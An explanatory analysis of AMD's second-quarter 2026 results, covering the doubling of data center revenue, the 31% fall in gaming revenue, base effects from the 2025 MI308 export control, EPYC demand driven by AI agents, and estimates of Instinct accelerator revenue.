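# AMD's second quarter of 2026: data center revenue doubles and gaming revenue falls 31%

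## What AMD reported and what each business sells

On August 4, 2026, the American chip designer AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion for the quarter ended June 27, a company record and 50% more than a year earlier. Most of the increase came from chips for data centers, the buildings full of servers that run cloud services and AI models. Data center revenue rose 107% to $6.7 billion. Gaming revenue, which comes from chips for consoles and PC graphics cards, fell 31% to $779 million.

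Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors and pays other companies to manufacture them. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, lists external manufacturing among the main costs of its divisions. At the end of June, AMD had also committed to about $30.3 billion of future payments, mainly for wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips), substrates (the small boards that carry the finished chips) and other components, and for cloud services under multi-year contracts. AMD's sales in a quarter therefore depend on the capacity it has booked with suppliers as well as on customer demand.

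AMD's financial year ends on the last Saturday of December, so its quarters do not exactly match calendar quarters. The second quarters of 2025 and 2026 both lasted 13 weeks, so an extra week does not distort the comparison between them.

### The three segments

AMD reports its business in three segments, meaning divisions whose revenue and operating profit it publishes separately: Data Center, Client and Gaming, and Embedded.

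Data Center, the largest segment, mainly sells EPYC central processors (CPUs) for servers and Instinct accelerators. A CPU is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs. An accelerator does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. AMD also calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs) because this type of chip began in computer graphics. The segment also sells networking chips and chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

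By August AMD had also launched Helios, a complete server rack that combines Instinct accelerators, EPYC processors, networking and software. None of the second quarter's $6.7 billion in data center revenue came from Helios shipments. Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, told analysts on the results-day conference call that the first racks would ship later in the third quarter (StatementDog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). AMD does not divide the $6.7 billion between EPYC and Instinct. On the call, Su and Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, said only that EPYC revenue grew by more than 70% and Instinct revenue more than doubled.

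The Client and Gaming segment has two revenue lines. Client covers processors for desktop and notebook PCs, which AMD sells mainly as Ryzen. Gaming covers semi-custom chips and Radeon graphics products.

A semi-custom chip is a processor that AMD designs for one customer's product, using AMD's existing processor and graphics technology. TweakTown (2026) lists the PlayStation 5, the Xbox Series X and S, the Steam Deck and the Steam Machine as devices that use these chips. AMD sells them to the company behind the device, such as Sony or Microsoft, so its revenue from them depends on that company's chip purchases, which may not match retail console sales in a given quarter.

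Radeon is AMD's line of graphics processors for PC gaming. AMD relies on board partners, firms that mount the processor and its memory on a card. Gamers pay for the whole card, so its price can rise because of parts that AMD does not make.

AMD's gaming revenue also excludes some sales to gamers. Ryzen desktop processors count toward Client revenue, even when AMD aims them at gamers, as it did with the recently launched Ryzen 7700X3D.

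Embedded, the third segment, sells chips that go inside network gear, aircraft and defense systems, test instruments, industrial machines, and robots. AMD reports costs that belong to no segment under All Other. These are mostly employees' stock pay and the gradual write-off of assets that came with past acquisitions.

AMD reports separate revenue figures for Client and Gaming but only a combined operating profit, which was $582 million in the quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the accounts how much the fall in gaming sales reduced AMD's profit. AMD explains in the 10-Q that neither business qualifies as a reportable segment by itself.

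AMD also gives more detail on Client revenue than on Gaming revenue. It reports that Client shipments rose 34% on the year and that the average selling price, which is revenue divided by the number of chips sold, fell 6%. It gives neither figure for Gaming, and it doesn't split the $779 million in Gaming revenue between semi-custom chips and Radeon.

One figure in the 10-Q comes close to measuring semi-custom sales. Revenue that AMD books over time on "custom products and development services" fell to about 4% of the company's total from 12% a year earlier, or to roughly $460 million from $920 million. That drop is larger than the whole fall in gaming revenue, even allowing for rounding, and Su said that graphics revenue fell too. The category therefore cannot match the semi-custom part of Gaming exactly, and it is a safer guide to the direction of semi-custom sales than to their size.

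### The revenue table

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tables that AMD attached to its press release. The changes follow from them.

| Business | Q2 2026 | Q2 2025 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 6,718 | 3,240 | +3,478 | +107% |
| Client | 3,062 | 2,499 | +563 | +23% |
| Gaming | 779 | 1,122 | −343 | −31% |
| Embedded | 977 | 824 | +153 | +19% |
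| Total | 11,536 | 7,685 | +3,851 | +50% |

Data Center revenue grew by $3,478 million from a year earlier, about 90% of AMD's total growth. Client and Embedded revenue together grew by $716 million, but the fall in Gaming revenue offset almost half of that.

Gaming revenue fell 31%, or $343 million, about a tenth of the amount Data Center gained by growing 107%. Had gaming revenue stayed flat, AMD's total revenue would have grown by about 55% instead of 50%.

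Gaming's share of AMD's revenue fell from 14.6% to 6.8% over twelve months, while Data Center's rose from 42% to 58%. Roughly two thirds of gaming's drop in share came from growth elsewhere in the company, and one third came from lower gaming sales. If gaming revenue had stayed at $1,122 million while everything else grew as it did, its share would still have fallen to about 9.4%.

Gaming brought in more revenue than Embedded in the second quarter of 2025, but about $200 million less a year later. This made Gaming the smallest of AMD's businesses, as Tom's Hardware noted in *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year, but gaming revenue plunged* (2026).

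The fall in gaming revenue is not visible in the segment totals, because all three segments grew. Client and Gaming revenue rose 6%, from $3,621 million to $3,841 million, because growth in PC processors more than offset the fall in gaming.

### Accounting terms

All the percentages in the table are year over year, meaning they compare a quarter with the same quarter one year earlier. Companies favor this comparison because many businesses are seasonal, and AMD notes in the 10-Q that its own revenue has usually been higher in the second half of the year. A sequential comparison compares a quarter with the one immediately before it.

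Gaming revenue rose 8% sequentially, from $720 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $779 million in the second, but fell 31% year over year. Data Center revenue rose on both measures, with a sequential increase of 16%. Gaming's year-over-year decline follows an unusually good second quarter of 2025, when AMD (2025) reported gaming revenue up 73%.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products sold. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD had $6,203 million left from revenue of $11,536 million, a gross margin of 54%. Operating income is what remains after also paying for research, marketing and administration. Those expenses were $4,213 million, leaving operating income of $1,990 million. Operating income excludes interest, gains on investments and income tax.

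Both results follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. AMD also publishes non-GAAP results, which leave out certain costs. The largest are $544 million for the write-off of acquired assets and $503 million of stock pay. Smaller amounts relate to acquisitions and a legal matter. Without these costs, operating income is $3,094 million, more than 50% higher than the GAAP figure, and gross margin is 56%. Revenue is the same in both sets of results.

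AMD's executives mostly used non-GAAP figures on the call. AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP results for the second quarter of 2025 both include a charge of about $800 million, mostly for inventory, which AMD took after the US government restricted exports of an Instinct model to China. According to StatementDog's transcript, Matt Ramsay, who runs investor relations, said at the start of the call that year-over-year comparisons would exclude the charge unless the speaker said otherwise.

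The charge explains why the press release shows non-GAAP gross margin rising 13 percentage points, from 43% to 56%, while Hu told analysts it had risen by a little over two points. Both figures are correct. The revenue table needs no adjustment because the charge was a cost and didn't affect revenue.

### AMD's stated reasons for the fall in gaming

AMD explained the 31% fall in three places, and the wording differs a little each time.

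In the press release, AMD says gaming revenue fell "due to lower semi-custom revenue" and does not mention graphics cards or prices as a cause. In the 10-Q, it says the fall was "primarily due to lower semi-custom revenue", which allows for other causes without naming any.

Su said on the call that gaming revenue fell primarily because of lower semi-custom sales "at this stage of the console cycle". Consoles stay on the market for years, and AMD has repeatedly attributed falling gaming revenue to the late stage of the current generation. Su said gaming graphics revenue also fell year over year because higher component prices across the industry had helped push up graphics card prices and had "weighed on overall demand".

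Su linked prices to the fall in gaming revenue only for graphics cards, and she did not put a dollar amount on their effect. For consoles, she cited only the cycle. HotHardware reported the two causes in the same order, with consoles first and graphics as an addition. The Tom's Hardware headline put "weighed on" beside "consumer demand" in general, which is broader than what Su said about the quarter's gaming sales, but the article gives the semi-custom explanation and then quotes her graphics remark in full. Su made a wider point about consumers elsewhere on the call, when she said AMD was planning for a weaker PC market in the second half of 2026 because of memory and component costs.

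Gaming revenue fell 15% over the first six months of 2026. In its 10-Q, AMD attributes the decline to semi-custom chips, partly offset by higher Radeon sales. For Radeon sales to be up over the half year but down in the second quarter, they must have been well up in the first, so the weakness in graphics cards that Su described was recent. Hu likewise said that semi-custom sales rose from the first quarter to the second while Radeon shipments fell. Consoles were still the main reason second-quarter gaming revenue was lower than a year earlier.

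Judging how much of the decline prices can explain requires evidence on memory and graphics cards. In August, AMD ranked semi-custom chips first and graphics second among the contributors to the decline. In November, it reported that third-quarter gaming revenue had fallen 40% to $773 million and cited lower semi-custom and graphics revenue together, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

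## How the comparison with 2025 shapes both percentages

AMD's second quarter of 2025 was weak for data center chips and strong for gaming chips, so comparing against it makes Data Center's growth and Gaming's decline look larger than comparing against most other quarters would. Economists call this a base effect.

The table below compares the first three quarters of 2025 with the same quarters of 2026, in millions of dollars. Gaming revenue for the first quarter of 2025 is AMD's first-half total minus the second quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) reported about $4.3 billion in Data Center revenue and $1.3 billion in Gaming revenue. The third-quarter 2026 figures come from AMD's results of November 3, 2026, which Blackwood (2026) summarized for the market research firm Jon Peddie Research in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*.

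| Quarter | Data Center 2025 | Data Center 2026 | Change | Gaming 2025 | Gaming 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,674 | 5,775 | +57% | 647 | 720 | +11% |
| Second | 3,240 | 6,718 | +107% | 1,122 | 779 | −31% |
| Third | about 4,300 | 8,546 | +97% | about 1,300 | 773 | −40% |

Data Center revenue fell 5% in the first quarter of 2025, from the $3,859 million that AMD (2025) showed for the fourth quarter of 2024 in its investor slides, and another 12% in the second. Second-quarter revenue was still 14% higher than a year earlier, so it was weak only compared with the quarters around it. Gaming revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was 73% higher than in both the previous quarter and the second quarter of 2024.

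### The export control on the MI308

On AMD's results call in August 2025, Hu attributed the 12% drop in Data Center revenue to US export controls on the MI308, the Instinct accelerator AMD made for the Chinese market.

By mid-April 2025 the US government had introduced a license requirement for exporting certain chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covered sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those places, wherever the buyer was. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about an event dated April 15, confirmed that the rule applied to the MI308 and warned that the company might not get licenses. AMD's second quarter had begun on March 30, so the rule affected nearly all of it.

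AMD could not ship the MI308 to China without a license, and in August the Department of Commerce was still reviewing its applications. On the call, AMD (2025) told analysts that the restrictions had "effectively eliminated" MI308 sales there.

Su expected shipments to resume once the licenses came through, but cautioned that most of the MI308 inventory was unfinished chips, which would take a couple of quarters to work through. AMD recorded no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025 and assumed none in its forecast for the fourth. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, AMD mentioned the MI308 only in notes about the previous year's charge. It credited Data Center growth to demand for EPYC and Instinct and did not cite a recovery in China.

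### Lost sales and the inventory charge

The export control hurt AMD's 2025 results in two ways. It reduced revenue through lost sales, and it left AMD with MI308 inventory and purchase commitments for chips it could no longer ship to their intended customers. The inventory and commitments led to the $800 million charge against profit. The charge appears in cost of sales, which rose 27% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, while revenue rose only 3%.

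AMD estimated in May 2025 that the license requirement would cost it $700 million of revenue in the second quarter and about $1.5 billion over the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *AMD Revenues Up 36% YoY in Q1 2025* (2025). That implies about $800 million of lost sales in the second half, which is separate from the charge of the same size.

Adding back the $700 million in lost sales raises Data Center revenue for the second quarter of 2025 from $3,240 million to $3,940 million. Growth to the second quarter of 2026 then falls from 107% to 71%. The lost sales equal a fifth of the $3,478 million that Data Center gained over the year, but adding them back cuts the growth rate by a third because it both reduces the gain and raises the 2025 base.

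The 71% is an estimate because nobody can observe lost sales. AMD forecast the loss about halfway through the quarter. When an analyst repeated the $700 million figure on the August call, Su did not dispute or update it. If the actual loss was $500 million, growth would be 80%.

The 71% may be too low, because the calculation adds Chinese sales to 2025 without adding any that the same rule may have prevented in 2026. The 2025 base was also weak for a second reason, which the $700 million doesn't cover. Su said AMD's accelerator revenue had fallen from a year earlier partly because the company was moving to its next generation, the MI350 series. Volume production of those chips began only in June, so they contributed little to the quarter. Still, $3,940 million would have been more than AMD's data center business brought in during either of the two previous quarters, so the adjusted base is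 not obviously low.

AMD reported record sales of its EPYC server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses in the second quarter of 2025. Instinct's weak base that quarter therefore inflates the growth of Instinct, and so of the whole segment, but not the growth of EPYC.

The charge distorts profit comparisons far more than the lost sales distort revenue. AMD's table for the second quarter of 2026 shows GAAP operating income "up 1585%", but this percentage means little because the company went from a loss of $134 million to a profit of $1,990 million. Without the charge, operating income in the second quarter of 2025 would have been about $666 million, and the 2026 figure would have been triple that. Excluding the charge also lowers the growth in non-GAAP operating income from 245% to 82%.

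The 82% growth still leaves out the profit AMD would have made on the lost sales. Hu said in August 2025 that the gross margin on Instinct chips was a little below the company average, which was then about 54%. If the MI308's gross margin was around 50%, the lost $700 million of sales would have added about $350 million in gross profit. With that profit included in the 2025 figure, non-GAAP operating income would have grown about 50%, roughly in line with AMD's total revenue growth.

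### Why gaming was strong in the second quarter of 2025

Gaming revenue rose 73% in the second quarter of 2025. AMD attributed the rise to both parts of the gaming business, citing higher semi-custom revenue and strong demand for Radeon graphics processors.

Semi-custom revenue grew by what Su called "a large double-digit percentage", partly because console inventories had returned to normal. Once console makers have sold off a surplus, their chip orders have to catch up with retail sales, so AMD's revenue can jump even if gamers buy no more consoles than before. Su had told analysts in May that the surplus had cleared, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), but first-quarter semi-custom sales were still down from a year earlier. The increase came in the second quarter, when console makers also began preparing for the holiday season.

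Radeon sales benefited from new products. AMD launched the Radeon 9070 series in the first quarter of 2025, and Su said first-week sales were more than ten times those of its best previous Radeon launch. AMD and its board partners were restocking every week. In the second quarter AMD added a cheaper model, the RX 9060 XT, and demand for the new cards still exceeded supply.

Unlike the Data Center figure, the gaming figure has no obvious correction. AMD sold $1,122 million of gaming products in the second quarter of 2025, and no outside rule had raised that total. But console orders recovered, stocking for the holidays began early, and a new generation of graphics cards came out, all at about the same time, which made the quarter hard to match a year later.

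### Other starting points

The next table compares the second quarter of 2026 with several other periods. The two comparisons with the second quarter of 2024 are approximate because they use revenue calculated from growth rates AMD published a year later.

| Comparison | Data Center | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | +107% | −31% |
| First quarter of 2025 | +83% | +20% |
| First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | +81% | −15% |
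| Second quarter of 2024 | about +136% | about +20% |
| First quarter of 2026 (sequential) | +16% | +8% |

Data Center grew quickly on every one of these measures. For Gaming, even the direction depends on the starting point.

The comparisons that show gaming revenue rising have a base effect too, because they start from weak quarters. Gaming revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 30% lower than a year earlier because semi-custom sales were still depressed. Revenue in the second quarter of 2024 was about as low, at roughly $650 million. Growth of 20% from either quarter mostly shows that AMD's gaming business was stronger in mid-2026 than at the bottom of its slump.

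Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 is fairer to both businesses, because each had one strong and one weak quarter in the first half of 2025. On this basis, gaming revenue fell 15%, about half the second-quarter decline. Data Center revenue grew 81%, but the lost MI308 sales still lowered the 2025 figure. Adding that $700 million back to 2025 revenue reduces the growth to 64%.

The comparison with 2024 covers two years, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the annual ones. Over that period, Data Center revenue grew by an average of about 54% a year and gaming revenue by about 10%. These rates suggest that in the second quarter of 2025, Data Center revenue was below its fast growth trend, while gaming revenue was temporarily above its slower one.

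### What the third quarter of 2026 adds

If a weak 2025 base had produced most of the 107% growth, growth should have dropped sharply in the third quarter of 2026, because the base for that quarter was about a third higher. By the third quarter of 2025, AMD was selling the MI350 series in volume and Data Center revenue had recovered to $4.3 billion. If revenue had stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level, year-over-year growth would have fallen to about 55%.

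Data Center growth slowed only to 97% in the third quarter, because revenue rose by a further 27% from the second quarter. If half of the $800 million in China sales that AMD expected to lose to the export control in the second half of 2025 belonged to the third quarter, adding that half to 2025 revenue lowers growth to roughly 80%. The second quarter's growth on the same basis was 71%, so growth adjusted for the export control probably sped up, although the headline rate slowed.

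Gaming revenue shows the base effect more plainly. It stayed between $720 million and $779 million in all three quarters of 2026, while the year-over-year change went from a gain of 11% to a loss of 40%. Nearly all of that swing came from the rise in 2025 revenue, which doubled between the first quarter and the third. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) ended its headline with gaming sales "plunge 40%". The percentage is correct, but gaming revenue was only $6 million lower than in the previous quarter.

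Flat revenue in the third quarter may still be a sign of weakness if gaming revenue normally rises before the holidays. Su said in August 2025 that console makers usually buy chips for the holiday season before the fourth quarter begins, and gaming revenue rose about 16% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third. The same rise in 2026 would have brought it to roughly $900 million and kept the year-over-year fall at about 31%, instead of the 40% that results from flat revenue. But one year is thin evidence of a seasonal pattern, and Su had forecast roughly flat gaming revenue for the third quarter of 2025.

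## Server processors and the demand from AI agents

EPYC revenue grew by more than 70% from an already strong second quarter of 2025, and AMD credits much of the new demand to AI agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug, and it can act on other computer systems. The model runs mainly on accelerators, but most of the actions run on CPUs.

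### What a CPU does beside an accelerator

An accelerator needs a CPU to run the operating system, fetch data from storage and the network, and pass calculations to the accelerator. Engineers call a CPU in this role a host processor and its server a head node.

When a chatbot answers a simple question, the CPU has little else to do. An agent gives it much more work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice:

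1. A program on a CPU gathers the request, the agent's instructions and the relevant files, and sends them to the model.
2. The model, running on accelerators, produces text that calls for a tool, in this case a search of the shop's payment records.
3. The program reads that text and queries the database. The database also runs on CPUs, which find and sort the records.
4. The model writes a short piece of code to reproduce the fault. To run it safely, the system starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the server. Developers call this a sandbox.
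5. A CPU runs the code in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

The cycle can repeat dozens of times before the agent finishes. An agent can also split a job among several other agents that work at the same time, often in separate sandboxes. CPU work therefore grows with the number of agents and the number of steps each one takes.

Wheatley (2026) writes in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. This is true of the tools that agents use, but the large models behind most agents still need accelerators.

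On the May 2026 results call, AMD (2026) told analysts that data centers had typically used one CPU for every four or eight accelerators and were moving closer to one for one. A cluster of 8,000 accelerators would need 1,000 CPUs at one to eight and 8,000 at one to one. Su said the ratio was hard to predict and that CPUs could outnumber accelerators if there were enough agents.

An analyst asked whether this growth would displace accelerators. Su called it "largely additive". But she said CPUs would make up a larger part of each gigawatt of computing. That leaves less electricity for accelerators in a data center with a fixed power supply.

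### Three sources of demand

AMD divides the server CPU market into host processors, dense servers for agents, and general computing. Host processors need fast cores (the parts of a CPU that run programs) because slow cores can leave expensive accelerators idle. Servers for agents need as many cores as possible because they run many sandboxes at once. General computing covers older server workloads, such as websites, databases and company software.

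In May, Su estimated general computing's growth at a low double-digit percentage. She said host processors were also growing, from a smaller base, and that agents would account for most of the market's growth. In August, she said agent servers were still the smallest of the three markets but would be the largest by 2030.

AI agents alone are unlikely to explain EPYC's second-quarter growth. Sales to enterprises (companies and institutions that buy servers for their own use) grew as fast as sales to cloud companies, at more than 70%. Su credited the enterprise growth to EPYC's performance and cost of ownership, and named buyers in finance, manufacturing, telecoms and retail.

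### How units and prices multiply to 70%

The second quarter was EPYC's fifth record quarter in a row, according to transcripts from StatementDog and AllMind (*Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Su said that units and the average selling price both grew by double-digit percentages, with units growing more.

Revenue is the number of chips sold times their average price, so growth in units and growth in price compound. If AMD sold 100 processors at $1,000 each in 2025 and 136 at $1,250 each a year later, its revenue would rise from $100,000 to $170,000. That 70% increase is nine percentage points more than the sum of the 36% rise in units and the 25% rise in price, because the 36 extra processors also sell at the higher price.

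Su's description suggests that unit sales probably grew between 30% and 55%, and the average price between 10% and 30%. If revenue grew by exactly 70%, a 10% rise in average price would mean 55% more units, while equal growth in both would mean a rise of about 30% in each.

Hu said in May that each new generation of chips has more cores, which raises the average price as customers move to newer models. The increase in the average therefore overstates how much more AMD charged for the same chip. AMD had also passed on some of its own rising costs, but Su said its goal was to ship "a lot more units". The growth is more likely to last than if AMD had mainly raised prices, because prices raised in a shortage can fall when it ends.

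### Why supply limited sales

AMD could probably have sold more EPYC processors in the first half of 2026 if its suppliers could have made them. Su said in August that supply had been tight all year because much of the demand was "unforecasted". AMD has to arrange manufacturing well before it delivers a chip, so it cannot immediately supply more when customers ask.

AMD needs wafers, substrates, and time on packaging and testing lines to produce finished processors, and a shortage of any one of these limits how many it can ship. Customers also need memory for the same servers. Su said in May that AMD was working with memory makers so that a memory shortage would not leave processors unused.

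When customers want more processors than AMD can deliver, extra supply quickly becomes revenue. If they want 150 and AMD has 120, getting 10 more from its suppliers raises sales to 130 without any change in demand. Su named added supply as one reason AMD could raise its forecast for the second half of the year.

The shortage had not ended by November. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in its summary of the third-quarter call, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), that management acknowledged demand exceeded supply. Wheatley, however, reports that Su saw no problem at AMD like the one investors feared at its rival Intel. The two accounts could both be true if AMD had enough components to meet its own forecasts but not all customer demand.

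### The Venice generation

AMD is expanding supply while it moves to a new generation of EPYC. Most of its recent sales have come from the fourth and fifth generations, code-named Genoa and Turin. The sixth, Venice, launched in July 2026. It has a new core design, Zen 6, and is made on a 2-nanometer process.

AMD says Venice delivers more than twice the performance per watt of leading x86 processors and up to 3.3 times that of leading Arm processors. The two main families of server CPU are x86 and Arm, each with its own set of basic instructions. AMD and Intel make x86 chips, while several other companies design Arm chips. AMD made these comparisons itself, and buyers' results will depend on the software they run.

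Capacity on a new manufacturing process is hard to get. AMD assembles its server processors from several small pieces of silicon called chiplets, and only some of them need the newest process. Su said this lets AMD start production with fewer wafers from the new process.

AMD began selling Venice in the third quarter, so it added nothing to second-quarter revenue. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that server makers had committed to more than 240 Venice models, 20% more than for Turin. Their first systems were due in the fourth quarter. Cloud companies were installing Venice in the same quarter and planned to rent it out from early 2027.

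AMD has also designed Helion, a rack for AI agents that is separate from its Helios accelerator rack. Helion's all-CPU version holds up to 144 Venice processors, which together can run nearly 74,000 threads (streams of instructions) at once.

### Forecasts and results

In August, AMD forecast that server revenue in the second half of 2026 would be more than 80% higher than a year earlier. StatementDog's transcript misprints the growth figure once as 8%, but Su later repeats it as over 80%, and S&P Global (2026) gives the same figure.

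AMD easily beat the forecast in the third quarter, when cloud and enterprise sales both more than doubled. If the last two quarters of 2025 were about equal, server revenue would have to grow only 60% in the fourth quarter for second-half growth to reach 80%. Server revenue growth has risen each quarter this year, from more than 50% in the first to more than 70% in the second and more than 100% in the third.

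In August, AMD forecast that server revenue would grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November, it expected revenue to double that year. Su said customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply.

AMD's forecast for the whole server CPU market has risen even faster. The last column of this table shows the 2025 market size implied by each 2030 figure.

| Date of forecast | Market in 2030 | Growth per year | Implied market in 2025 |
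|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $60 billion | about 18% | $26 billion |
| May 2026 | over $120 billion | over 35% | $27 billion |
| August 2026 | about $220 billion | over 50% | $29 billion |

The starting points are nearly the same, so almost all of the increase comes from a faster assumed growth rate. Small changes in that rate greatly change the market's size after five years. At 40% a year instead of 50%, a $29 billion market would reach about $156 billion.

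In November, AMD repeated the $220 billion figure, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast it had just raised for its own 2027 sales. In slides from July, AMD (2026) put its share of server CPU revenue at 46%. If the market grows 50% in 2027 and AMD's server revenue grows 70%, that share rises to 52%, in line with AMD's stated goal of more than half the market. If AMD's server revenue doubles instead, the share rises to 61%.

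Taking that much of the market from rivals in one year would be difficult. Alternatively, the market could grow much faster than 50% in 2027 and more slowly afterward. It would have to grow by 84% for AMD to double its revenue and end with half the market.

### Intel, Arm and market share

Figures from outside AMD also show strong demand. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) reports that server CPU shipments rose to 8.13 million in the third quarter, while PC processor shipments fell.

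Intel benefited too. Revenue at its Data Center Group rose 59% in the second quarter, a record, according to *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). EPYC grew a little over 70%. By this rough measure, about five sixths of EPYC's growth came from market growth that benefited both companies, and the rest came from outgrowing Intel. The comparison is imperfect because Intel's figure covers a whole division.

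Server CPU sales at both companies also grew far faster than the low double-digit rate Su gave for general computing. Either AI already accounted for a good part of those sales, or general computing was growing unusually fast.

AMD gained on Intel. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU sales, put AMD at 34.1% of the x86 market for PCs and servers in the second quarter (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*). Intel won back some of that market in the third quarter with strong desktop sales, but AMD's share of server processors rose to 35.5% (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*).

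The 35.5% is well below the 46% on AMD's slides, most likely because the lower figure is a share of chips sold and the higher one is a share of revenue. If so, and if both figures cover the same market, AMD's average server processor sells for about one and a half times as much as Intel's.

Some of AMD's gains may depend on Intel's difficulties. Intel's data center revenue grew strongly again in the third quarter, but Wheatley reports that its shares fell more than 30% in a day on a weak forecast and doubts that it could meet demand. Customers who cannot get Intel chips have a reason to try AMD's, and some may return when Intel can deliver. Intel also told Martin that it had a growing number of long-term supply agreements, which should help it keep buyers.

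x86 market shares leave out Arm, which is the harder competitor to measure. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, reports figures from the research firm IDC. They count the value of whole servers, including the accelerators inside, so a rack with a few Arm CPUs and dozens of costly GPUs adds its full price to Arm's share. The 45% therefore says little about how many CPUs Arm designers sell. It does show that Arm is strong in AI systems, where AMD wants to supply host processors.

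Su accepted in May that Arm had a place in data centers. She expected large cloud companies to use both Arm and x86 processors, and said that even those designing their own CPUs were still buying many from outside suppliers. OpenAI has since chosen AMD's Turin as the host processor for its first custom accelerator systems.

### The risk of over-ordering

During a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need. A cloud company that expects to receive only 80% of its order can ask for 125 processors to get 100, or place the same order with both AMD and Intel. Once supply catches up, it cancels the extra orders or uses up its stock, and its suppliers' sales fall, as AMD's console chip sales did during the earlier surplus.

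The best evidence against over-ordering is sell-through, meaning sales by server makers and distributors to final customers. EPYC's enterprise sell-through had set records for four quarters in a row by the second quarter of 2026, and it set another in the third. If server makers and distributors had only been stockpiling processors, sell-through would not have kept rising.

Sell-through is much less informative about cloud companies, which buy processors for their own data centers, because AMD records a sale whether they use a chip or store it. Su said in November that cloud companies had deployed large numbers of EPYC servers, and she pointed to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which more than 10 million people had activated in six weeks. Activations show interest in agents, but not how much CPU time people will use once the novelty wears off, or who will pay for it.

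Customers overstating their needs to secure supply would affect AMD's market forecasts more than its past sales. Su said in May that AMD had based the new forecast partly on customers' long-term plans and partly on its own analysis of computing tasks, so inflated plans would make the forecast too high. AMD has also built up inventory to meet the expected demand, so it would bear part of the cost of canceled orders.

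The third-quarter results make a collapse in orders look unlikely in the short term, and AMD's 2027 forecast is based on customer plans. Its estimate of a $220 billion market in 2030 is far more speculative, since that estimate nearly quadrupled in nine months. Su expects server supply to improve in 2027. If unit sales keep growing once customers can get processors on time, that would be much stronger evidence of lasting demand than growth during a shortage.

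## AI accelerators, Helios and the large customers

Data Center revenue grew 107% in the second quarter while EPYC revenue grew a little over 70%, so Instinct revenue must have grown much faster, though AMD has said only that Instinct revenue more than doubled.

### What accelerators do

An AI language model consists largely of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. To produce a token (a word or part of one), the computer multiplies the model's input by those weights, which takes billions of multiplications and additions. Most of these don't depend on each other's results, so an accelerator, which has thousands of small calculating units, can do many of them at the same time. A CPU has far fewer units and takes much longer.

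The chip also has to keep fetching the weights from memory, and its calculating units sit idle until the weights arrive. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. If a model is too large for one accelerator's memory, engineers split it across several, which have to exchange results constantly.

AMD's main accelerators in the second quarter were the MI350 series, which had been in volume production for about a year. On the August call, Hu attributed Instinct's growth to rising sales of this series to AI labs, cloud companies, start-ups, national laboratories and government-backed AI projects, according to StatementDog's transcript. Customers used the chips for training and for inference (running a finished model). The successor, the MI450 series, began shipping in volume in the third quarter.

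### An estimate of Instinct revenue

The segment totals and EPYC's growth rate allow a rough estimate. Suppose EPYC grew by exactly 70% and the segment sold nothing but EPYC and Instinct. If all $3,240 million of Data Center revenue in the second quarter of 2025 had come from EPYC, it would have grown to $5,508 million, leaving $1,210 million of the 2026 total for Instinct. Every dollar of 2025 revenue that came from Instinct instead takes $1.70 away from EPYC's 2026 figure and adds it to Instinct's. In millions of dollars:

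Instinct in Q2 2026 = 1,210 + 1.7 × Instinct in Q2 2025

AMD did not publish the 2025 figure either, so the table tries four values. All the amounts are estimates, in millions of dollars.

| Instinct, Q2 2025 (assumed) | EPYC, Q2 2026 | Instinct, Q2 2026 | Instinct growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,658 | 2,060 | 312% |
| 750 | 4,233 | 2,485 | 231% |
| 1,000 | 3,808 | 2,910 | 191% |
| 1,250 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 167% |

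The last row is close to the upper limit for Instinct revenue. In November, AMD expected its data center AI revenue to pass server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网. AI revenue was therefore probably still lower than server CPU revenue in the second quarter, which would put Instinct below half of the segment's revenue, and half is about $3.4 billion.

The lower end is less certain. AMD said in July 2024 that quarterly sales of its MI300 accelerators had passed $1 billion for the first time, and Su later said accelerator revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was lower than a year before. A figure of $750 million to $1 billion for that quarter fits both statements. It would put Instinct revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at roughly $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion, within a wider range of $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion.

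The result does not depend much on the other assumptions. If EPYC grew by 75%, the figure in the second row would fall by about $125 million. Including networking and reconfigurable chips, which the formula omits, would probably change it by a similar amount.

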